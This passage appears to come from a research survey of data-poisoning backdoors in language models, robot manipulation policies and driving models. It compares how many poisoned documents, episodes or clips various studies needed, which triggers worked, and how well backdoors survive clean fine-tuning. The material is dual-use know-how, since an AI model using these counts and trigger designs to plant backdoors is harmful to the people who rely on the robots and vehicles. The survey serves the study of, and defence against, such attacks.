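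The clean training that followed barely weakened the backdoor. In the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger, the rate was 30% after pre-training and 92% after fine-tuning on example tasks and conversations. It was then 91% after training on human preferences and 93% after trial-and-error practice on computer tasks. The backdoor became much more visible after fine-tuning, probably because the model had only then learned to issue commands in the format the test used.

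With less poison and the rarer trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model fell from 20%, in the best run at a poisoned share of 0.1%, to the 1.4% already reported for 2,500 documents. All of these models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data fell together, and the results are consistent with either one determining success.

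Other studies also disagree about how well backdoors survive clean fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of simple backdoors to 0% in a model with 1.5 billion weights and to below 5% in one with 1 billion. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in web and customer-service agents still worked more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples. The attackers in the second study had poisoned 25% to 50% of the original fine-tuning data, so their backdoors may have been much stronger to begin with.

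### Why size helps in one case and hurts in the other

Later training overlaps more with one kind of poison than with the other. Graf and colleagues' preference has no trigger and affects answers to ordinary questions, which fine-tuning also changes in general. Hu and colleagues' clean training contained no examples that taught the model to ignore the trigger, so in the toy model it would not change the trigger's weight. Larger models tend to learn more from the same examples, which could make them lose a preference more completely during fine-tuning and also keep a rare rule that fine-tuning never contradicts. Neither study tested this explanation.

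Differences in the amount of poison don't explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues gave all three model sizes identical data. Graf and colleagues trained their larger models on more poison at each share, which should have made the effect more persistent, yet those models retained less of it.

The variety of the poison may matter, since Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts while Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents. The measurements may matter too, since Graf and colleagues compared the shift before and after fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues mainly report success rates in the finished agent. If we computed retention for Hu and colleagues' largest model, it would be about 300%, because the backdoor was hard to detect before fine-tuning. The two studies' model sizes also overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights. Putting both kinds of poison into the same models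 and fine-tuning them in the same way would show whether the attacker's goal is what reverses the trend.

The evidence so far suggests a different deciding quantity for each goal:

| Attacker's goal | What decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor with a trigger absent from clean data | Poison count, nearly independent of dataset size | Souly and colleagues: 250 documents at four model sizes |
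| Wrong response to something that clean data also show | Local share | Churina and colleagues: 5–9% false answers at a local share of 10%; Nightshade: about 2% of related images |
| Preference that clean data rarely contradict | Exposures before fine-tuning; little survives it in larger models | Graf and colleagues: similar shifts from similar amounts of poison at different shares |
| Complex action that must survive later training | Unclear; far more than 250 documents, and model size matters | Hu and colleagues: 20% success at a share of 0.1%, 1.4% with 2,500 documents |
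| Damage to the whole model | Probably poison share, with no clear threshold | Halder and colleagues: power law whose exponent varies with model size and training time |

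## How few poisoned demonstrations have changed robot manipulation policies?

Three poisoned recordings among 320 clean ones were enough to stop a real robot arm from doing its task whenever the instruction contained a trigger word (Bühler and Schutera, *!Imperio, smolVLA*, July 2026). This result is the nearest thing robotics has to the 250-document experiment. In robotics, a policy is a model that chooses a robot's movements. Manipulation policies control arms and grippers, and they mostly learn from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Each demonstration is one episode.

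### Three poisoned episodes beside 320 clean ones

Bühler and Schutera used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model by Shukor and colleagues, on a low-cost arm called the SO-101. The arm had to pick up a Lego brick from a random position and put it on a black square. An operator recorded 400 episodes of 15 seconds each, 320 for training and 80 for testing.

The researchers first trained a model on the clean episodes for 100,000 steps. They then trained three copies of it for another 40,000 steps each, adding zero, one or three poisoned episodes to the 320 clean ones. The poisoned episodes were meant to make the arm move to one fixed position and stay there. They tested each copy 30 times with ordinary instructions and 90 times with instructions that contained the trigger word.

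| Poisoned episodes | Poison share | Task success, ordinary instruction | Task success, trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 0.3% | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | about 50% | 0% |

As the top row shows, even the unpoisoned model's success rate fell from 50% to 27.8% (25 of 90 trials) when the instruction contained the strange word. The poison's effect is therefore best measured from 27.8%. One poisoned episode cut the 25 successes to 6, and three cut them to none.

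Bühler and Schutera also compared the joint angles that each model predicted with those the operator had used in the 80 held-back episodes, on a scale where 1 is the best match. With one poisoned episode, the score stayed at 0.94 whether or not the trigger word was present. After the trigger word, the robot still moved roughly as it should and then failed, so it had not learned the attacker's fixed position. With three poisoned episodes, the score fell to 0.17 and the arm locked into that position.

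The robot failed about half of its ordinary trials, which Bühler and Schutera attribute to a hard task, a 30-second limit and modest hardware. With only 30 ordinary trials per model, a real drop of 10 or 15 percentage points in the success rate could have gone unnoticed, so the evidence that the poison did no harm on ordinary instructions is fairly weak. The experiment also covered just one task, one trigger word and one clean dataset, and the researchers trained only one model for each poison count.

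### A single episode works in some training runs

In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for each setting, and their results show how misleading a single run can be. They fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model with 7 billion weights, on tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks each. They used a version of the LIBERO-Spatial suite with 432 episodes. The backdoor was meant to make the gripper open and drop its object within a twentieth of a second of the trigger appearing.

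| Poisoned episodes | Poison share | Attack success, visual trigger | Attack success, trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 22 | 5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| about 5 | 1.25% | 99.8% | 66.7% |
| about 1 | 0.31% | 98.7% | 31.2% |

The averages for the trigger word combine runs in which the attack nearly always worked with runs in which it almost never did. With about five poisoned episodes, the success rate averaged 66.7% across three runs with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points, which is possible only if two runs were close to 100% and the third was close to zero. By the same reasoning, with about one poisoned episode the attack worked in one run and failed in the other two. Bühler and Schutera also used a trigger word, so a second run with their three poisoned episodes might have turned out differently.

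Counting episodes also understates the amount of poison. Episodes averaged 123 frames, and the attack altered about half the frames in each poisoned one, so one episode contained roughly 60 poisoned frames. Training ran for 15,000 steps with two samples per graphics processor at each step, so the model saw poisoned frames about 34 times for every processor used. That is not far below the 50 to 90 examples that changed GPT-3.5-turbo's language, but the two figures aren't equivalent because neighbouring frames are so alike.

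The visual backdoor was reliable only under narrow conditions. When Xu and colleagues moved the trigger from the corner of the image to the centre, the vision-only attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. On a real arm, where the trigger object shifted in the camera's view as the arm moved, poisoning 4% of the episodes gave 20% success over 200 trials. The number of poisoned episodes that is ample in simulation may therefore be far too small for a physical robot.

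### Five episodes and a harder goal

Many different errors can make a robot fail, but an attacker who wants it to ignore its instruction and carry out a different task has to teach it to approach the right object, grasp it, carry it and put it down in the right place. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tested how well five poisoned demonstrations could teach a robot to do this.

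Researchers replaced 5 of the 500 demonstrations in LIBERO-Spatial with poisoned ones and trained OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA. Two existing methods redirected the robot to the attacker's task in 7.6% and 14.8% of 500 trials, and the researchers' own method did so in 86.4%. Their method assumes full access to the model and its training, whereas the existing methods change only the data. An outsider who uploads demonstrations to a shared collection has no such access, so the lower figures better indicate what that person could do with five poisoned demonstrations.

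Huang and colleagues' method also started from a model that had already trained on clean data for 150,000 steps, while the existing methods started from the basic OpenVLA weights. That extra training may explain some of the gap. However, the pattern was similar across four models and all four suites, where Huang and colleagues' method averaged 78% and the better existing method averaged 15.5%.

The same five demonstrations were much more effective at disrupting the original task. With the two existing methods, the robot failed the instructed task in 94% and 87% of triggered trials on LIBERO-Spatial, compared with 6% for a clean model tested with the same object. With both methods, the robot also nearly always approached the trigger object. But with one method, about half of all trials failed between lifting the object and releasing it, and with the other, a similar proportion failed between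 releasing it and leaving it stably in place.

Extra access made much less difference on this suite when the goal was only to make the robot fail at its original task. Huang and colleagues' own method caused failure in 96% of triggered trials, only slightly more often than the better of the two data-only methods. They also ran the attack from *BadVLA* (2025), which requires control of training and aims only to make the robot fail. It caused failure in 83% of trials, less often than either data-only method.

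Redirection became reliable on at least one model with many more poisoned demonstrations. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the existing methods, and in its original experiments poisoned demonstrations made up 10% of the training demonstrations. LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations for each of the ten tasks in a suite, so this meant about 55 poisoned demonstrations beside 500 clean ones. The two studies' averages over the four suites compare as follows.

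| Model | About 55 poisoned demonstrations (Zhou and colleagues) | 5 poisoned demonstrations (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 97% | 13% |
| OpenVLA | 58% | 8% |

The studies used different objects and target tasks, so they support only a broad comparison. With about 500 clean demonstrations, an attacker who controls only the data seems to need more than 5 poisoned ones for this goal, and about 55 can be enough. Both studies used nearly the same amount of clean data, so the number of poisoned demonstrations and their share of the data both rose about tenfold.

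π0 and OpenVLA had the same poison in Zhou and colleagues' tests and still differed by nearly 40 points. Both failed the original task almost every time. OpenVLA more often reached for the attacker's object and then fumbled it, and an object that was hard to grasp made this worse. When the target was a knife, OpenVLA finished the attacker's task in only 26% of trials. The number of demonstrations needed for redirection therefore depends partly on how good the robot is at the attacker's task, which has nothing to do with poisoning.

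Huang and colleagues also tried their method on a real arm. They trained one policy for four tasks, using 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations for each. All the poisoned demonstrations had the same goal, moving a blue cup to a white plate, so the relevant count is probably eight poisoned demonstrations and 800 clean ones. In 80 trials with the trigger, the robot completed the attacker's task 46 times and failed its assigned task 72 times. It also failed its assigned task in 32 of 80 trials without the trigger, so the 72 failures overstate the poison's effect.

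### The published counts side by side

Most robotics papers report the share of training data that was poisoned, not the number of samples, which makes their attacks hard to compare with the language-model results. The table converts shares to counts where the dataset's size is known. "Data" means the attacker can change training recordings but not the training process. It does not cover getting the trigger in front of the robot later, which every backdoor requires.

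| Study | Clean episodes | Poisoned episodes | Share | Attacker's goal | Access | Setting | Result with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | 320 | 1 | 0.3% | Stop the robot | Data | Real arm | 6.7% task success (27.8% without poison) |
| Bühler and Schutera | 320 | 3 | 0.9% | Stop the robot | Data | Real arm | 0% task success |
| Xu and colleagues, *DropVLA* | about 431 | about 1 | 0.31% | Drop the object | Data | Simulation | 98.7% dropped (visual trigger) |
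| Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor* | 90–100 per task | about 10 | 10% | Make the task fail | Data | Real arm | about 90–98% failed |
| Huang and colleagues, existing methods | 495 | 5 | 1% | Do a different task | Data | Simulation | 7.6% and 14.8% redirected |
| Huang and colleagues, own method | 495 | 5 | 1% | Do a different task | Full training | Simulation | 86.4% redirected |
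| Huang and colleagues, own method | 800 | 8 | 1% | Do a different task | Full training | Real arm | 57.5% redirected |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA* | about 480 | about 20 | 4% | Do a different task | Data | Simulation | 58% redirected, average of three models |
| Zhou and colleagues | 500 | about 55 | 10% | Do a different task | Data | Simulation | 97% (π0) and 58% (OpenVLA) redirected |

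Disruption took about 1 to 10 poisoned episodes in these studies. Successful redirection attacks by someone who controlled only the data used about 20 to 55. These are mostly the amounts researchers chose to test, not the smallest amounts that would have worked. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports a disruption attack that succeeded 93% of the time in LIBERO with under 2% of episodes poisoned, or fewer than ten episodes if each suite had its standard 500. The attack worked less often on tasks with more varied demonstrations, perhaps because the robot had more chances to recover.

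Like Bühler and Schutera, Guo and colleagues tested SmolVLA on an SO-101 arm, but they used the arm's starting position as the trigger. They tried poisoning several different shares of the data and chose 10% as the best balance between a strong attack and good ordinary performance. That is about three times as many poisoned episodes as Bühler and Schutera used, in a dataset less than a third of the size. A small change in starting position is probably much harder to detect than a strange word, so the model may need more examples to learn it.

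Guo and colleagues' main results do not include an unpoisoned model that starts from the trigger position, so we can't tell how many of the failures came from the poison and how many from an awkward start. When Bühler and Schutera ran the equivalent test, the trigger alone nearly halved task success.

Poison can also be counted in units other than episodes. Some policies learn by practising in a simulator, where an attacker could tamper with the simulated objects instead of the recordings. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026), researchers trained a policy to handle five household objects after replacing one object's collision model, which defines the shape that the simulated gripper touches. The policy got worse mainly at handling that object. Only one object was poisoned, but the change affected every practice run with it, so the local share was 100%.

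### When researchers add more poison

If an attack needs a certain number of poisoned episodes, its success should rise steeply up to that number and then level off. Li and colleagues tested an attack that redirects the robot to a different task, poisoning 2%, 4% and 10% of the episodes. Each LIBERO suite has about 500 episodes, so these shares are roughly 10, 20 and 50 episodes. The attack's average success over the four suites was as follows.

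| Model | About 10 poisoned | About 20 poisoned | About 50 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 61% | 75% | 76% |
| SpatialVLA | 51% | 52% | 63% |
| π0-fast | 28% | 43% | 41% |

The individual suites don't consistently show the levelling off by 20 episodes that appears in OpenVLA's row. On the suite of long tasks, OpenVLA went from 8% to 19% to 49% and was still climbing. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0-fast went from 44% to 82% and back down to 41%. Swings of that size suggest that repeat runs would differ a lot. On LIBERO-Goal, π0-fast stayed at about 3% at every amount of poison, so something else limited the attack there.

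Li and colleagues found that the backdoor's success rose at first and then declined as training continued, which they attribute to the model relying more heavily on the clean data. In the toy model with an invented trigger, further training can only bring the backdoor closer to its full strength, because clean samples are assumed not to change the trigger's effect. That assumption may fail for robot demonstrations, since the clean ones show the same tables, objects and instructions as the poisoned ones.

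The same study seems to contradict *DropVLA* on which triggers work best. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded 67% of the time with a trigger word and 46% with a visual trigger, while in *DropVLA* the word was less reliable. The number of poisoned episodes may explain the difference. The trigger word in *DropVLA* failed only when about five or fewer episodes were poisoned, and it worked every time with about 22. Li and colleagues usually poisoned about 20.

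Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of the demonstrations and redirected a real Franka arm in 50% of trials. They also report a 20% success rate for an attack that makes the gripper open, which is the *DropVLA* attack under an earlier name. The arm, the poisoned share, the number of trials and the result all match those in *DropVLA*, so the 20% result should not count as a second confirmation.

### Three episodes or 230?

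None of these studies held the number of poisoned episodes fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. Those that varied the amount of poison kept the clean dataset at roughly the same size, so the number and share of poisoned episodes rose together. The robot results therefore can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned episodes or their share of the dataset.

The community collection behind SmolVLA has 22,900 episodes in 481 datasets. If the attack needs a share of about 1%, as in Bühler and Schutera's experiment, an attacker would have to contribute about 230 poisoned episodes. If it needs a fixed number, three would be enough. Bühler and Schutera give the figure of 230 and say it is still open whether the effect holds at that scale and whether the near-constant count found in language models carries over.

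Whether an attacker needs 230 poisoned episodes or three matters more for detection than for the attacker's effort. The attack reuses existing recordings, so even 230 poisoned episodes would take no robot and no new demonstrations. The average dataset in the collection has about 48 episodes, so 230 would fill nearly five such datasets, while three would be a small part of one. A reviewer who watched 229 episodes chosen at random, or 1% of the collection, would expect to see two or three poisoned ones if there were 230, but would have about a 3% chance of seeing any if there were three.

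A reasonable argument for the lower number is that no clean episode contains the invented trigger word, and in language models the number of poisoned samples needed stayed nearly constant under that same condition.

Policies trained on more varied data could take more poisoned demonstrations to backdoor. Bühler and Schutera trained their policy on one task, and all its instructions were about moving a Lego brick. In a policy trained on the community collection, a backdoor would have to work across many tasks, robots and camera positions. Li and colleagues' attack averaged 82% on the LIBERO suite where the robot picks up different objects, but 28% on the suite of long tasks. They attribute the low figure to the variety of the long tasks, which a few poisoned demonstrations could not cover.

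Clean demonstrations may also oppose the poison directly. In ordinary mixed training at a 1% poison share, Huang and colleagues found that the weight changes from clean and poisoned demonstrations conflicted 68% of the time. Chen, Long and colleagues, in *ATAAT*, attribute the failure of conventional attacks on robot policies to this kind of interference. If each added clean demonstration brings more opposition, a fixed number of poisoned ones would not be enough. But the conflict Huang and colleagues measured was weak, averaging −0.1 on a scale where −1 means directly opposed and 0 means unrelated. Their measurement was also for redirection, which competes with the clean task more than freezing in one position does.

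The length of training could also change the answer. In Bühler and Schutera's final 40,000 steps, each place in the training batch would have held data from the three poisoned episodes, out of 323, about 370 times. If a developer trained for the same number of steps on all 22,900 episodes, with three still poisoned, that would happen only about five times, a 70-fold drop. A developer with that much data would probably train for longer, which would raise the number, and giving some recordings extra weight would change it again.

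Bühler and Schutera also poisoned the last stage of training, whereas community data usually go into an earlier one. A robot's owner then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of their own task, which may weaken a backdoor. When Huang and colleagues trained their backdoored model for 5,000 more steps on clean demonstrations, its rate of redirection fell from 86% to 73%. Success on the ordinary task fell too, so part of that drop probably reflects a general decline in skill. Their attacker had full control of training, and a backdoor planted through three uploaded episodes might be more fragile.

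The number of poisoned demonstrations needed may also differ when the trigger is an ordinary object, because clean recordings that show the object lower the poisoned share of all recordings that show it. Zhou and colleagues ran many of their tests with a packet of cookies because it appeared nowhere in the suite they poisoned, but a large collection of household recordings would probably contain many cookie packets.

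The clean datasets in the table range from about 90 to 800 episodes, and the community collection is nearly 30 times as large as the biggest of them. A first test could use the much smaller LIBERO, whose four suites together hold 2,000 demonstrations. Researchers could train on the same five poisoned episodes with 500 clean ones and then with 2,000, training longer on the larger set so that each episode is used equally often in both. They would need several runs at each size, because the *DropVLA* results show that the same few poisoned episodes can work almost perfectly in one run and fail in the next.

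## How much poisoned data have driving models needed?

Published attacks on driving models have mostly poisoned between 1% and 50% of the training data, whereas 250 poisoned documents made up at most 0.0035% of a language model's training tokens. The difference is much smaller when measured by the number of poisoned samples. Where the size of the driving dataset is known, the smallest successful attacks used roughly 100 to 1,600 poisoned images or short recordings.

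A driving system must find lanes, vehicles and people in its camera images (perception), forecast where other road users will go (prediction), and choose its steering and speed (control). Some newer systems use one model for several of these tasks. Researchers have attacked each part, almost always using public datasets or simulators.

### Perception

The lowest count comes from lane detection, which finds the lane boundaries in an image. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tried up to 100 poisoned images that paired an arrangement of traffic cones with a false lane boundary. The attack succeeded about 96% of the time with under 3% of the data poisoned. They looked for the same arrangement in common traffic datasets and found none, so probably every training image with that arrangement was poisoned, a local share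 of 100%. In a physical test, a vehicle running the poisoned model crossed its lane and hit a bush.

Later researchers have not always aimed for so little poisoned data. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives 10% as an example of a "small portion" of the training data.

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) attacked object detectors using a trigger that already appears in ordinary photographs, a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker changes only the labels, so that the detector mistakes the person for a stop sign or misses the person. In the main runs, they relabelled 1,779 (1.5%) of the 118,287 training photographs in MS-COCO, a general dataset rather than a driving one. In test videos, the attack worked on 95% to nearly 100% of the frames that showed the trigger.

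Success rose with the amount of poison, then levelled off once the poison exceeded 0.9%, or about 1,065 photographs. Training ran through the data ten times, so these photographs gave about 10,600 exposures.

That threshold may reflect the share of trigger-matching photographs that were poisoned, rather than their number. The 1,779 photographs appear to be all the ones that matched the trigger. If the remaining matches kept their correct labels in the runs with less poison, then 1,065 poisoned photographs were 60% of the matches, and a detector that reports the most likely label should switch at around 50%, or 890 photographs. But if Zhao and colleagues left the remaining matches out of the training data, every match in the data was poisoned in every run, so the share can't explain the threshold. They write only that they controlled the number of samples containing the trigger, which is consistent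 with both possibilities.

### Poison on the roadside

An attacker may not need access to the dataset. *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) described an early attack that poisons the data through the scene a car records while its developer continues to train its model. The paper used a driving simulator and a model that reads traffic lights. After training in one town, the model read only 66% of the lights correctly in a second town. The developer then retrained it there, which raised its accuracy to 98%.

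The attacker put electronic billboards beside some of the second town's 37 traffic lights. During retraining, each billboard showed a different picture for red, yellow and green. Honest annotators labelled every light correctly, but the model learned to rely partly on the pictures. After retraining, the attacker swapped the pictures.

| Lights with billboards | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|
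| 0 | 98% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 9 | 64% |
| 18 | 62% |
| 37 | 34% |

Three lights are 8% of the town's total. If the 37,200 images in the retraining set were spread evenly over the lights, about 3,000 of them came from those three. The attacker altered only those three places, and the car recorded the images itself.

Increasing the number of lights with billboards from 9 to 18 lowered the model's accuracy by only two points, while increasing it from 18 to 37 lowered it by 28. This is probably because the model still had to rely on the lights themselves when some had no billboard, and at 37 every light had one. Accuracy also depended on how much of the model the developer retrained. With 18 billboards, it fell to 62% when all the weights could change and to 74% when only the last fifth could.

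### Prediction

*Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) attacked models that forecast a nearby vehicle's path. The trigger was an unusual path in the two seconds before the forecast. The paper counted an attack as successful when the poisoned model's error exceeded the clean model's by more than 1 metre, which is about the space between each side of a typical car and the edge of its lane.

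They tested four shares. On Argoverse, a dataset with 206,000 training sequences, the shares correspond to these counts:

| Poison share | Poisoned sequences | Success, randomly chosen sequences (four models) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,300 | 70–86% |
| 10% | 20,600 | 73–90% |
| 20% | 41,200 | 80–93% |
| 50% | 103,000 | 81–96% |

Ten times as much poison raised the attack's success rate by only 10 to 19 percentage points for any one model. The attack already worked well at the lowest share, so the minimum needed is probably well below 10,300 sequences. On nuScenes, a smaller dataset with 32,000 training sequences, poisoning 5% (1,600 sequences) gave a success rate of 74% to 77% by the same measure of average error.

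Pourkeshavarz and colleagues raised their attack's success rate to between 80% and 91%, with 5% of the data poisoned, by choosing which Argoverse sequences to alter. Their results for chosen sequences at higher poisoning shares are doubtful, because the paper also reports the same sixteen success rates for one to four attacking vehicles.

Heavy poisoning was also easy to notice. At 50% poisoning, one model's error was within half a metre of the clean model's on only 42% of ordinary inputs.

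A more recent kind of driving model, called a world model, predicts upcoming video frames. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned a world model that passes its predictions to a second model, which plans the car's path. The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. In the poisoned clips, the rider was visible in the first four frames and gone from the next four, so the world model learned to expect an empty road. The planner was trained only on clean data.

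| | No poison | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from the predicted video | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Rider missing and planner fails to slow | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

Unusually, Shuai and colleagues published an audit of their counts. The size of their attack at the 2.5% setting can be given as four different numbers. They had 744 frames with the rider, which gave 1,268 distinct training clips because clips overlap. Each pass through the data drew 853 of those clips, so the full 20 passes would give about 17,000 exposures.

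The 853 poisoned clips are 2.5% of the 34,149 records in the training and validation sets combined, or 3% of the 28,130 training records alone. The training records come from about 700 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, so 853 clips are equivalent to roughly 21 scenes. That is within the range of 20 to 55 poisoned episodes that redirected robot arms.

Inputs other than the intended trigger also set off the backdoor. A rider in blue caused the full failure 25% of the time and a yellow bicycle 31%, while the clean model failed this way 12.5% of the time with the yellow rider. But the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one on ordinary video and planning, so a routine test would not have raised suspicion.

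### Models that answer questions about the road

Vision-language driving models take camera images and a written question, and reply in words. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, fine-tuned two of them on DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about nuScenes scenes. Their trigger combined graffiti on a wall with a non-English question, and they also tested each alone. The attack's success rates with 2.5%, 5% and 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned were as follows.

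| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 10%, 15%, 65% | 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Other language only | 60%, 95%, 100% | 95%, 90%, 100% |
| Both | 75%, 85%, 100% | 75%, 95%, 100% |

Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests only about 20 test cases per setting, so small differences mean little. The gap between the two halves of the trigger is far too large to result from having so few test cases. One possible reason is that city streets already have graffiti, while the driving questions are mostly in English. The gap may also arise because, as Wang and colleagues argue, the part of the model that processes images stayed fixed during training and tends to ignore small changes in texture.

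*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also used a trigger that resembles things in ordinary footage. The attack aims to make the model answer late by producing long, irrelevant text. Poisoning 5% of the data was too little when the trigger was a bicycle's reflection. The paper reports a success rate of 2.87% at that share and 70.92% at 20%.

*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier attack that made a model recommend sudden acceleration in 92% of tests with a red balloon and 0.3% without one. The attack relied on a special training objective, so it is a poor guide to what someone could do by contributing data alone.

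### Control

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, attacked driving models trained by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recordings in which each action carries a reward. The trigger was a coordinated manoeuvre by two other cars, and the poisoned recordings rewarded a sudden left turn in response. Chen and colleagues then tested the models in a simulator and counted the drives that failed to reach their destination.

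With 10% of the data poisoned, the simplest manoeuvre made every drive fail on easy, medium and hard roads. The most complicated one made 90% of drives fail on easy roads, 73% on medium roads and 56% on hard roads. Without the trigger, the poisoned models failed in up to 34% of drives. Chen and colleagues chose 10% to match earlier work, then tried 20%, 30% and 40%, which strengthened the attack but made ordinary driving worse.

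The learning method also mattered. One of their models simply copied the recorded actions. The trigger took it much further from a clean model's path, but on hard roads it failed in 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% without.

The attacker also planted more recordings than the 10% figure includes. Chen and colleagues added an equal number of harmless recordings of similar manoeuvres, because without them a single passing car triggered a backdoor that was meant to require two.

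Behavioural cloning trains a model to copy recorded actions. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, poisoned such a model's training data in a simple car-racing game. They added a small red square to 5% of the frames in which the driver accelerated, or 2.31% of all frames, and left the recorded actions unchanged. The trained model then accelerated about 96% of the time when the square appeared. With a less conspicuous patch, the rate was 80%, and reaching nearly 100% required patching 20% to 25% of the accelerating frames.

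A 96% success rate is a poor guide to how well the car drives, because the harm depends on when the red square appears. When Kalra and colleagues showed it on 100 randomly chosen frames of a drive, the average score dropped only from 833 to 795, since accelerating is often the right thing to do. When they chose critical moments instead, with the same poison, the average score fell to about −4,700.

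### Why the shares look so high

The table lists a low poison share at which each attack had a clear effect, with a count where the dataset's size allows one.

| Study | Task | Poison share | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Lane detection | under 3% | up to 100 images | about 96% success |
| Zhao and colleagues | Object detection | about 0.9% | about 1,065 photographs | success levels off |
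| Patel and colleagues | Traffic lights | 8% of lights | 3 lights, about 3,000 images | accuracy falls from 98% to 77% |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Prediction, nuScenes | 5% | 1,600 sequences | 74–77% success |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Prediction, Argoverse | 5% | 10,300 sequences | 80–91% success |
| Shuai and colleagues | Video prediction and planning | 2.5% | 853 clips per pass | 70% full failure |
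| Wang and colleagues | Questions about the road | 2.5% | unknown | 75% success |
| Chen and colleagues | Control | 10% | unknown | 56–100% of drives fail |
| Kalra and colleagues | Control | 2.31% | unknown | about 96% success |

Driving models' smaller datasets explain much of the difference between the shares of poisoned data used against them and against web models. Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor by poisoning 300 images in a web dataset of 3 million, or 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues' attack levelled off at a share 90 times as high, but this was only about 3.5 times as many samples. The rest of the gap is due to the web dataset being 25 times as large. In Shuai and colleagues' data, 250 clips would be 0.9%.

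Counts of 10,000 or 100,000 poisoned samples come from researchers choosing a round percentage and showing that it works; dataset size can't explain them. Chen and colleagues say they took 10% from earlier work. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues started at 5%, where most attacks already succeeded, and Shuai and colleagues started at 2.5%. These percentages are upper limits on what the attacks needed.

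Triggers that also occur in clean data probably require a larger share of poisoned data in some cases. The weak results for graffiti and reflections fit this explanation, and so does one reading of the umbrella experiment. But it can't explain the high shares in general, because neither the cone arrangement nor the red square appeared in clean data.

Even a rare trigger could matter for a fleet. Chen and colleagues searched 50,000 records of real traffic for their three trigger manoeuvres and put their frequency at 0.065% to 0.13% of all occasions when one car passed another. If a manoeuvre appeared in 0.13% of a million clips, there would be 1,300 clean examples of it. A hundred thousand poisoned clips (10%) would far outnumber them, but 250 would make up only 16% of the clips showing the manoeuvre.

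The weakest explanation is that attacks are harder when the model actually drives. In such closed-loop tests, each action changes what the model meets next, so it may recover from a mistake or compound it. Most of the studies with high shares scored single images, forecasts or answers instead. Chen and colleagues ran closed-loop tests, and their simplest attack succeeded every time at the lowest share they tried. Kalra and colleagues' results suggest that the timing of the trigger affects the outcome of a drive far more than additional poison would.

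### What public data cannot settle

No one has published a poisoning test on a company's production fleet data. The nuScenes recordings behind several of these results total less than six hours of driving, whereas Patel and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles. None of the studies kept the number of poisoned samples fixed while adding clean data, so they can't show what would happen as a dataset grew to fleet size. Outsiders also don't know how often a given trigger appears in a fleet's recordings, how many poisoned clips a company's checks would remove, or whether the car's other sensors and safety rules would catch the resulting error.

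The answer also depends on who the attacker is. Han and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, consider a dishonest annotation firm, since many developers pay outsiders to label their recordings. A firm that labels a tenth of a company's data can poison more clips as the dataset grows, so a larger dataset would not protect the company even if the attack required a fixed share of the data. If an attacker can alter only three road junctions, the number of poisoned clips depends instead on how often fleet cars pass those junctions and which recordings the company keeps.

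## How do driving and robot developers give rare situations extra weight?

Developers can upweight rare situations either by drawing some examples more often or by counting their errors more heavily.

Flooded roads make up 0.1% of the clips in the hypothetical driving dataset. A developer who wants them to make up 10% of training has to draw each of those clips 100 times as often as equal sampling would. For any category,

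weight = (share of training the developer wants) / (share of the data)

Multiplying the clip's error by 100 has a similar average effect without any extra draws.

A developer can choose a weight by hand for a category of rare situations, such as floods. A program can also set the weight from measurements, such as the model's error, how unusual a clip looks or whether an operator had to take over. A poisoned sample can change those measurements, so it can affect its own weight when the weight is set automatically.

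### Picking rare events out of fleet recordings

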